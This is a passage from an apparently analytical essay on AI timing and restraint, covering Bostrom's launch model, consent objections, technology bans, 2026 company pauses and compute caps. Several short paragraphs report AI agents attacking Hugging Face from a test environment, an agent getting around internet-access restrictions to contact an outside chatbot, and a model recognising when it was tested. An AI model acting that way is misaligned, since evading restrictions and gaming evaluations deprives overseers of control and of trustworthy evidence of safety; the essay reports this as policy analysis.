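The assumed death rate also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population, but the model uses a rate of 2.5%. Both rates can fit an average of 40 remaining years of life, because most people alive today are far from old and will die late in that period. At the actual death rate, waiting another year when the risk is 32% would lose about 0.5 points and still gain 1.6. The error matters less for delays of several decades, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

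Bostrom also considers discounting and caution about risk. If the only benefit is a longer life, discounting the future favours a later launch, because the distant centuries count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can favour an earlier one, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement. Caution about risk lengthens the wait, because few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Even with these factors included, Bostrom finds that long waits still generally make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate rate.

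### Priority to the worse off

People with different prospects should want different launch dates. A healthy 20-year-old can wait 15 years for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old probably can't. Poor or seriously ill people also have less to lose if the launch goes wrong. Bostrom concludes that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should aim for an earlier date.

That conclusion depends on who counts as worst off. Some people think a full life lasts about 70 years and that living much longer adds little. On that view, the young have the strongest claim, because an early launch might deprive them of a normal lifespan, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive today mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one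 month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that many very old people want to go on living, but not that they would want to live another thousand years.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out who would receive the benefits. If the new treatments went first to the rich, or to citizens of the country that built the system, poor people elsewhere would run the same risk for a smaller gain. The case for speed on their behalf needs some assurance that they would get the treatments too.

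### Fast to the capability, slow to deploy it

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favors moving quickly until someone can build AGI, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

Bostrom thinks safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to practise on weaker systems and can't know which methods the final one will use. Once they have the system, they can examine it directly and have it help with the work. He assumes very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. A pause is therefore most useful just after AGI becomes possible, and in many of his scenarios the best length is between a few months and a few years. Sometimes it is worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach this productive period sooner.

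In another version of the model, researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by a fifth. The probability of failing a test equals the system's current risk. A system with a 95% risk almost always fails, but one with a 20% risk passes nearly as often as one with a 10% risk. The best plan is then to launch soon after a run of good results and keep working after bad ones, instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

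This advice assumes that a dangerous system is reasonably safe to study. But the Hugging Face attack came from agents in a test environment, and if a system can do serious harm before its makers deploy it, building it sooner brings the danger sooner. Astra could also often recognise when it was being tested, and if a system can do that, passing its tests may be weak evidence that it is safe.

A late pause also comes when competition is fiercest. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he acknowledges that such leads last only a few months. If American and Chinese projects are level, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

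Bostrom's position is closer to Amodei's than its emphasis on speed suggests. Both want extra time only once researchers have models worth studying, and Amodei thinks they now do. Anyone who thinks AGI is nearly here can therefore use Bostrom's argument to support slowing down soon.

### Who agreed to the operation?

One reply to Bostrom's model replaces the gamble with a certain outcome. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk could also mean the share of humanity a launch is expected to kill. Suppose a launch would definitely kill 97% of people and give the other 3% about 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they have now, so the launch is worthwhile under the simple model. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even a little about future generations should prefer this launch to one with a 97% chance of killing everybody,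 since the survivors could have children.

Bostrom answered that the simple model only shows when life expectancy rises, and was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He also sees a difference between killing people at random and letting technology advance. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the 97% figure much less useful as a guide to policy. Once fairness and the difference between killing and allowing deaths matter, longer average lives can't justify a launch on their own.

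The surgery comparison is also flawed because a patient chooses an operation and mostly risks their own life, whereas a launch would risk everyone's. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström insists on informed consent and would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in the model. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000.

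Supporters of speed could reply that a halt also affects people who never agreed to it, including patients who might otherwise have lived. That weakens the case for requiring consent for every policy. Halting still differs from continuing, because a government can lift a halt if voters change their minds, while extinction would be permanent.

Häggström also objects that the model leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves that analysis to later work. Häggström regards this as a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom publish a case for speed without taking responsibility for it. The complaint is only partly fair, because the paper's subtitle limits its scope to "Existing People" and Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he presents surgery as the appropriate comparison without adding that this comparison leaves out everybody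 not yet born.

Häggström also feared that Amodei would read the paper as encouragement to press ahead, though Amodei has since called for pacing.

Another objection is that the simplest model ignores outcomes worse than death. A superintelligence, or a few people in control of one, might keep others alive in misery. If failure were as bad as losing 1,400 good years, the condition would become (1 − 2*P*) × 1,400 > 40, and the tolerable risk would fall to about 49%.

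People might also live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which they become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. Humanity could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would bring today. But he treats such breakthroughs as a variation on the main model and doesn't estimate how likely they are. A government that halted frontier AI could spend heavily on ageing research and let scientists use narrower AI for it, which would reduce the number of deaths during the halt.

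### Stagnation as a catastrophe

The third argument concerns everyone who might live in the future. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defines existential risks as those that are both global and terminal. For one person, a terminal outcome can be death or a life sentence in prison. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he applied the same idea to humanity and listed permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe. In this outcome, people survive but never reach technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest achievable productivity and control over nature.

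By that standard, a world that permanently capped its computing might count as a catastrophe even if everyone in it were content. A follower of Illich or Daly would find this bizarre. The disagreement is about whether people who never exist lose anything. If they do, a contented society that stays small forever wastes nearly all of humanity's potential; otherwise, a restrained society need only consider the people who actually live in it.

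Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* estimates that we lose more than ten trillion potential human lives for each second we delay settling our supercluster of galaxies, even counting only biological humans. If potential people count, this seems at first to be a reason to move as fast as possible.

He nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts at least a billion years, 1% of it is at least ten million years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a five-year halt would be justified if it reduced the risk by half a millionth of a percentage point.

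Some people doubt that this applies to AI. A superintelligence that replaced humanity might settle the galaxies itself, whereas an asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave nobody to do so. If the AIs had lives worth living, a strict utilitarian might not see the future as wasted. However, the replacement would be a disaster for the humans it killed, and nobody knows whether the AIs would be conscious or create anything of value. That uncertainty is a reason to wait, since a delay loses so little on this view.

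Bostrom's two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. In 2003 he already wrote that people who care mainly about those now alive should give more weight to speed, because technology might arrive too late to save them. The 2026 paper develops that part of his argument in detail.

### A ten-year halt judged three ways

Suppose a ten-year halt would reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%.

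The growth argument against the halt is that it would reduce incomes. If more capable AI would have raised growth from 2% to 4% a year, incomes after ten years would have been about 21% higher without the halt. But few people in a rich country would accept an extra one-in-ten risk of death for a raise of that size. Lost growth is therefore a good reason to reject this halt only if the danger is much smaller or the expected boom much larger.

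For people now alive, whether a ten-year halt is worthwhile depends on the death rate. With the constant rate in Bostrom's model, 22% of them die during the halt. Their life expectancy is about 1,120 years with an immediate launch and 990 with the halt, so the halt is a mistake. At actual death rates, only about 8% would die during the halt. Waiting would then give them a life expectancy of about 1,170 years, so the halt would be worthwhile.

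The halt raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, and the ten lost years hardly matter to the long-term future. The serious danger is that the halt never ends, but it is still worth having if the chance of that is below about 11%.

Bostrom gives two reasons why a temporary halt might become permanent. One is that people tend to postpone a frightening decision each time it comes due. The other is that the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, which gives them good reason to leave the risk to their successors. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single international body controlled the timing.

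A halt can also fail to make AI as safe as intended. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when one would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the halt, AI may advance in a sudden, dangerous leap once it ends. The example assumes a reduction from 20% to 10%, and each of these problems would make that reduction smaller.

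All three arguments are much stronger against a permanent ban on superintelligence that people could eventually make safe. Such a ban would give up the extra growth for good, leave everyone alive today to die of old age unless medicine found another way to prevent it, and risk the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as curtailing humanity's potential. The arguments therefore count more against Sanders and Casar's permanent ban than against MIRI's conditional halt, although a future Congress could repeal the American ban and it would not bind other countries.

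## Whether a feasible technology can be held back

Bostrom's launch dates, MIRI's halt and Amodei's checkpoints all depend on people being able to hold AI back if they want to, which many doubt. At the US Senate hearings of 2023, a senator and an industry witness both compared AI to a genie out of its bottle. In *Emphasizing Deliberation and Critical Thinking in an AI Hype World*, Rogers (2025) favours slower and more deliberate use of AI, but still calls banning or abandoning a technology "unlikely to work".

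The usual argument is that if a technology is feasible and somebody would gain by building it, somebody will, because nobody can stop every company, government and secret group. On this view, a country that abstains only leaves the gains to others.

This conclusion includes no date. If restraint delayed superintelligence from 2030 to 2060, the argument would still have been right, but supporters of a halt would have got much of what they wanted. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people often treat a temporary delay as worthless.

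Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts also thinks economic pressure is weaker than the argument implies. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The example is weaker evidence for AI, because investors are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

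### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, states the idea of inevitability more carefully. His technological completion conjecture is that all "important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology will be obtained", provided that scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease".

Bostrom argues that a neglected technology gradually becomes easier to develop as instruments and understanding improve in other fields, until even a tiny effort is enough. Researchers may also reach the same capability by another route. On this view, funding decisions affect when people get a capability, but not whether they eventually do. MIRI's worry about home computers follows the same reasoning.

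Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to achieve. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A ban on superintelligence that lasted forever would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming what is in dispute.

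The conjecture is also compatible with a halt of ten or even a hundred years, because it concerns the long run. Bostrom notes that people who obtain a capability may never use it. Because the conjecture applies only if scientific and technological development continues, opponents of a technology have one certain way to prevent it, which is to end all such development. That would resemble "reversion" in Tegmark's list of futures, and hardly anyone in the AI debate wants it.

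### Giving up a field, or only part of it

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became alarmed about new technology after talking with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. According to *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems* (Dixon, 2000), Joy raised the possibility of "relinquishment", meaning that scientists would voluntarily give up research in these areas.

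Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In an excerpt in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he says that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He did accept a narrower version, fine-grained relinquishment (Foresight Institute, *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*), in which scientists would forgo a few especially dangerous things, such as tiny machines that can reproduce in the natural environment, and develop the rest of the field.

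Another reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, argues that voluntary relinquishment is a "utopian fantasy", because billions of people want the benefits, and that enforced relinquishment would be a "frightening dystopia". It adds that governments failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are fairly easy to detect. Grace, however, counts nuclear non-proliferation among the world's more impressive feats of coordination. Both have a point, since nine countries have the bomb and many others that could have built one have not. A limit with this record would be a great success if each violator added only a little danger, but not if the first violator could cause a catastrophe.

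Most current proposals for limiting AI are fine-grained in Kurzweil's sense. MIRI, for example, would leave existing models and self-driving cars alone. Kurzweil's remark about economic suicide is little argument against such proposals, because he was talking about technological progress as a whole. But general-purpose AI is hard to give up narrowly, because its dangerous form may also be its most profitable one.

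### A race between two countries

Grace uses simple games to test the claim that a country must build a dangerous technology because its rival will. Two countries each own property worth ten units, and building the technology costs one unit. If only one country builds, it takes everything the other owns. If both build, neither can take anything, and each has wasted one unit.

In a second version, building also creates a 50% chance of a disaster in which both countries lose their ten units. The table gives the average result for each country.

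| Who builds | Plain race | Race with a 50% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0 for each | 0 for each |
| Only country A | A gains 9, B loses 10 | A loses 1, B loses 10 |
| Both countries | Each loses 1 | Each loses 6 |

In the plain race, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. If B refrains, A gains 9 instead of nothing, and if B builds, A loses 1 instead of 10. The same is true for B. Both countries therefore build and end up worse off than if neither had.

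The risk of disaster changes this. A country that builds alone has an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11, so on average it loses 1. If it expects its rival to refrain, it now does better by refraining too. If it expects its rival to build, it should still build, because losing 6 is better than losing 10.

The result depends on how likely the disaster is. If its probability is *p*, a country that builds alone gets 9 − 20*p* on average, and if both build, each gets −1 − 10*p*. If *p* is below 45%, each country does better by building whatever the other does, so both build. Between 45% and 90%, each does better by making the same choice as the other, and above 90% neither has any reason to build. The payoffs are invented, as Grace stresses, so the percentages don't apply to real AI.

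In the middle range, each country will refrain only if it trusts the other to do the same. Suppose the risk is 50% and A thinks that B will refrain with probability *q*. A's average payoff is −10(1 − *q*) if it refrains and −6 + 5*q* if it builds, so refraining is better only if *q* is above 80%. If A is only 70% sure that B is holding back, it will build, even though both countries would prefer that neither did. Inspectors could make each country more confident that the other is refraining.

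Restraint also requires both countries to fear the disaster enough not to build. If B puts the risk at 20%, it will build regardless of what A does. A may put the risk at 60%, but once it knows B's view, it does better by building as well, so one government that considers the risk acceptable is enough to start the race.

Inspection can help even if nobody expects a disaster. If B would discover A's project early and quickly start its own, A could no longer gain 9. Its only choice would be between neither country building and both building, and A would prefer neither. This works only if B can catch up in time. If AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, a head start of a few months might be decisive, and inspectors would have to notice the breach almost immediately.

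Grace imagines a friend objecting that the other side will build AI anyway and has worse values, so its victory would be worse than ours. She responds with a larger model in which each side divides its effort between making AI more powerful and making it safer. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, the rival works only on speed, and half the value of one side's safety work reaches the other. Even then, the careful side does best by working only on safety and letting the rival win, because the winner's system is half as safe as it could be.

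The model assumes that a racing rival would adopt safety methods developed by others, but real companies might not if the methods slowed them down. Grace concludes only that it is far from obvious whether a country should speed up or slow down.

President Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" describes a plain race. A government that holds this view may think the risk of disaster is small, in which case evidence of the danger would matter more than inspectors. Inspectors would help more if the government already fears disaster but doesn't trust its rival.

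### Four technologies under restraint

Grace lists technologies that she thinks people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including geoengineering, human cloning and various weapons. Her colleagues at AI Impacts have studied a few cases in detail. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but passed it up because of harm that would mostly fall on others.

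Biological weapons, human cloning, recombinant DNA and nuclear power are all on Grace's list, but they are very different tests of restraint.

| Technology | Incentive to go ahead | How visible a breach is | How long restraint held | Was it deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Moderate, because they are cheap but hard to control | Low | Treaty in force since 1975, with serious secret breaches | Yes |
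| Human reproductive cloning | Weak | Low in the laboratory, higher after a birth | Since the late 1990s, as far as anyone knows | Yes, mostly through national laws and professional norms |
| Recombinant DNA | Strong | Moderate | A partial moratorium of about seven months, then safety rules | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Strong for a country, weaker for a single company | Very high | In Italy, more than 30 years | Yes in Italy and Germany, uncertain in the United States |

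The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, took effect in 1975. The treaty has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. This was possible because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the Soviet programme as the best example of a government secretly doing something most people consider unethical.

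Most countries have nevertheless kept out of germ warfare. One reason, which Grace herself raises, may be that the weapons aren't very useful, since an epidemic can spread back to the attacker. The American government could tolerate cheating by other countries because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up advanced AI might have no comparable deterrent.

Human cloning became a practical concern in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone. But there was never much demand for human cloning, since cloned animals often die young or before birth, and a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for the clones to grow up.

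Grace finds the related case of genetically altered people more informative. Countries have barely pursued this, though she thinks it could make them more competitive. They have reached similar positions without an explicit agreement. When a Chinese scientist used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became babies, China imprisoned him. The law didn't stop him, but the government enforced it even though his work might have given the country a lead. Such behaviour is hard to reconcile with the inevitability argument.

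Scientists restrained their own research on recombinant DNA. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that still barred the riskiest experiments. Scientists had a strong incentive to continue, because the methods promised fame, and the work later created an industry. Breaches were fairly easy to detect, since few laboratories could do the work and anyone who wanted credit had to publish. The authorities relaxed the rules as experience accumulated.

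Asilomar is better evidence for pacing than for an indefinite halt. The biologists stopped for less than a year, agreed on precautions and resumed, which is roughly what Amodei wants AI companies to do at each checkpoint. Pausing was easier for the biologists because they were a small academic community and gene technology had hardly any investors yet. AI companies would have to slow down while competing for customers and capital.

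### What countries gave up by rejecting nuclear power

Nuclear power has the best-documented costs of the four cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares countries that responded very differently to it. France embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants.

Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed its four plants by 1990. A later government that favoured nuclear power estimated the cost of this decision at more than €50 billion. It planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in a 2011 referendum, shortly after the Fukushima accident.

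Germany decided to phase out nuclear power in response to Fukushima and closed its last plants in April 2023. Shutting down half of its plants increased operating costs by about $1.6 billion a year and caused a further $1.8 billion in climate damage. It also led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, mostly because coal plants ran more. The country saved about $0.2 billion a year by avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents. So voters and politicians in a rich country can hold back a profitable technology for years, even when doing so causes more harm than the technology would.

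The United States nearly stopped building nuclear reactors without anyone voting to stop. Regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes during construction, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts can't tell whether anti-nuclear activists intended this or regulators just had little reason to care about cost. If nobody intended it, the near-halt was a side effect of safety policy rather than a fully deliberate limit.

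Restraint can also weaken when demand rises. By 2025, AI companies were looking to nuclear power to run their data centres. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* says the American government was speeding up nuclear projects in ways that raised serious safety concerns. The institute opposes this policy.

### Why restraint held, and whether AI is similar

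AI Impacts attributes much of the restraint to social norms. A drug company that deliberately infected volunteers with covid to test a vaccine, against the regulator's rules and medical ethics, would have risked a fine, and other doctors and scientists might also have refused to deal with it. During the pandemic, such trials could have made vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had been approved.

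A norm can depend on very few people. For decades, hardly any climate scientists studied geoengineering, which is deliberate intervention in the climate, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on studying it, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. Opposition from scientists and activists still blocked most experiments.

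Holding back the use of a technology can also hold back its development, because builders usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. When countries stopped building reactors, engineers lost the chance to learn this way, and nuclear power remained expensive. The effect may be weaker for AI, because a company can improve a model in its own laboratory without selling it.

AI Impacts is cautious about how far these cases support restraint, mainly because of who would have profited. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but the benefit would be spread over the whole world and no company could charge for it. AI companies face a stronger temptation because they can charge for their product.

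The cases also come from a project that was looking for successful restraint, so they show that restraint is possible but not how often it works. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only geoengineering, nuclear power and the deliberate infection of vaccine volunteers as investigated. It describes weapons and human genetic engineering as plausible but unexamined cases.

Jeffrey Heninger, who did the case studies, argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that existing institutions have already achieved long pauses. He adds that governments can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. Once designs and skills exist and the benefits are clear, more people are able to copy the technology and want to. On this view, a ban on superintelligence is more likely to work before anyone builds it, and it is too late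 to ban today's models.

Heninger also considers what happens when some countries ignore a restriction. Russia and China approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was in the West. Being less cautious therefore didn't help them overtake the leaders. This example is less reassuring for AI, since Amodei estimates that Chinese models are only six to twelve months behind American ones.

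The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI may be how much failure of restraint the world can tolerate. If Italy rejects nuclear power and France doesn't, Italians still avoid the plants they didn't want. Two nuclear plants produce roughly twice as much waste as one, so even partial restraint reduces the harm. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, restraint that worked as well as it has for nuclear power would still be inadequate.

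### AI systems that organisations gave up

Organisations often decide against AI systems, though usually without thinking about superintelligence. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why. It sorts the reasons mentioned in academic papers, journalism and reports into six groups, then looks for those reasons in real cases.

Most of the cases came from a public database of AI incidents and controversies, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched it for entries in which the organisation had responded by suspending, scrapping or withdrawing something, and found 143. They removed 52 that didn't involve AI or in which the system wasn't abandoned. Of the 91 abandoned systems that remained, 85% had already been in use.

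Because such a database mostly records public scandals, Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. The 28 respondents described 12 abandoned systems, many of which never reached users. In both the database and the survey, most cases of abandonment had more than one reason.

| Reason for giving up the system | 91 cases in the database | 12 cases in the survey |
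|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from users, experts, staff or the public | 48 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 1 |
| Difficulties in development | 26 | 11 |
| Lack of money, computing power, time or skills | 4 | 6 |
| Problems within the organisation | 3 | 8 |

Some of the database figures in the study are inconsistent. A summary table lists 10 cases with organisational problems instead of 3, and gives slightly different figures for three other reasons. Either way, ethical concerns dominate the public cases, whereas the practitioners mostly gave up because something didn't work or they lacked the means to continue.

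The contrast comes partly from the sources. A system that fails in a laboratory rarely makes the news, and a spokesperson may prefer to give a practical reason for withdrawing a system. Stanford University withdrew its language model Alpaca after critics said it spread misinformation, but the university's public statement mentioned only the cost of maintaining the model. Twelve cases from volunteers are also too few to estimate how common any reason is.

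Many abandoned systems returned in some form. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later operated them in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept the rest. Several survey respondents said their organisations would probably try again with more time or staff.

Some organisations in the survey gave up building a system because buying one was cheaper or easier. One of them had been developing its own language model to compete with the industry. When such an organisation buys from a larger AI company instead, it has abandoned a project, but society has no less AI. The survey therefore refutes the idea that organisations build whatever they can, but it does not show whether anyone can stop the few companies that could build the most capable systems.

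### When AI companies stopped for a while

Those few companies did stop some of their work in 2026. According to its own account in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused part of its training in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The two-week pause applied to models it was preparing to release and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

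In September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that the company then paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a newer version of Astra that it had planned to release publicly in October.

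Anthropic described its own pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped cybersecurity tests run by outside organisations and, for several weeks, paused training in the riskier simulated environments. The six-week delay to its next model came later in the year.

These pauses show that a leading AI company can stop valuable work at short notice, even under heavy competition. They are a harder test than human cloning because the incentive to continue was very strong. But they were short or covered only some activities, and they followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies or worried their staff. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders mostly had to rely on its account.

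Anthropic had meanwhile weakened its promise to stop in more serious circumstances. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, had committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Sanders and Casar cited the companies' promises to stop in support of their bill that September, seven months after Anthropic had made its promise conditional.

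Anthropic's revised policy makes sense in Grace's game. A company well ahead can pause without losing its place, but one that pauses alone in a close race loses ground while its rivals can still cause the disaster it fears. The change of policy is therefore evidence against relying on one company's promise, but not against an agreement that binds all companies, because that would remove Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge.

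The pauses of 2026 don't show that such an agreement would work either. To show that, several companies would have to stop the same kind of work at the same time, let outsiders check that they had stopped, and keep to the agreement even when one of them saw a chance to get ahead.

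## Whether limits on compute limit AI

As algorithms improve, any ceiling on compute gradually limits AI less. How long a ceiling remains effective depends on how fast researchers improve their methods and whether they need a lot of compute to do so.

### A trigger and a cap

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that crosses this threshold has extra duties but may still train the model and later build a larger one, whereas a cap at the same figure would forbid both. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) calls compute thresholds the most popular way to decide which developers must carry out extensive risk assessments.

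The distinction between a trigger and a cap matters most when the threshold is wrong. If a trigger is too low, the developer of a harmless model does some unnecessary paperwork, and the assessment can reveal the mistake. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore describes thresholds mainly as a first filter for finding models that need a closer look. If a cap is too low, nobody can find out whether the forbidden model would have been harmless, and if it is too high, it permits the system it was meant to prevent.

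### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a yearly rate. If methods improve threefold in a year, a fixed amount of training compute can do at the end of the year what would have taken three times as much at the start. Researchers call compute adjusted for this progress "effective compute".

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of a little under three each year. Their data covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

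Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale, which allowed them to compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that capability *C* rises with the logarithm of training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much additional compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Llama models, with one training recipe per family. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

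The main weakness is the estimate of *k*, because each Llama family has only four models. Two families give values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply four- or fivefold progress a year. The third gives 0.12, which implies twentyfold progress. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from no progress to fiftyfold progress a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers match a capability that others have already reached. For each level on a widely used index, a MIRI researcher found the smallest training run that had reached it, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

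Results for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so the headline figure depends heavily on the method of averaging. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable and noted that newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on benchmarks. But the critic still forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the following year.

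Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a latecomer can train a small model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. This method requires a more capable model to learn from, and under a cap nobody could train a new one above the limit. The MIRI figures are therefore better evidence of how fast existing capabilities spread than of how far AI would advance under a cap.

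| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | Halving every 5 to 14 months | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6 times | 1 to 50 times | Mostly pre-training, leading models |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times around an overall guess of 20 | Catching up with existing capabilities |
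| Epoch AI | About 10 times | 2 to 50 times | All training, as a best guess |

Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so all of these estimates rest on little data. The 2024 estimate also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which Epoch AI now calls clearly false. Epoch AI adds that much of the progress may come from better training data rather than algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about a fourfold gain per year.

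### A 10²⁵ cap after five years

Suppose governments cap every training run at 10²⁵ operations and never change the limit. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after one year a run at the cap would achieve as much as a run with 3 times the compute using the original methods. The multiple would be 9 after two years and 243 after five.

| Yearly improvement in methods | What the cap is worth after five years | Cap that would have held capability steady |
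|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 243 times as much, or 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations | 4 × 10²² |
| 6 times | 7,776 times as much, or 7.8 × 10²⁸ operations | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| 10 times | 100,000 times as much, or 10³⁰ operations | 10²⁰ |

The last column shows how far governments would have to lower the cap to stop capability from rising. MIRI's draft agreement lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. At full speed, those chips could carry out 4 × 10²² operations in about a month and 1.3 × 10²¹ in less than a day. A government that kept lowering its cap would eventually have to inspect very small groups of chips.

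A fixed cap on the size of training runs would still slow AI, because the runs would otherwise keep growing while methods improved. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the compute behind notable models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. If methods improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year without a cap and threefold with one. With a cap set at the size of the largest existing runs, the progress otherwise made in five years would then take about eleven. If methods improved sixfold a year, it would take about nine.

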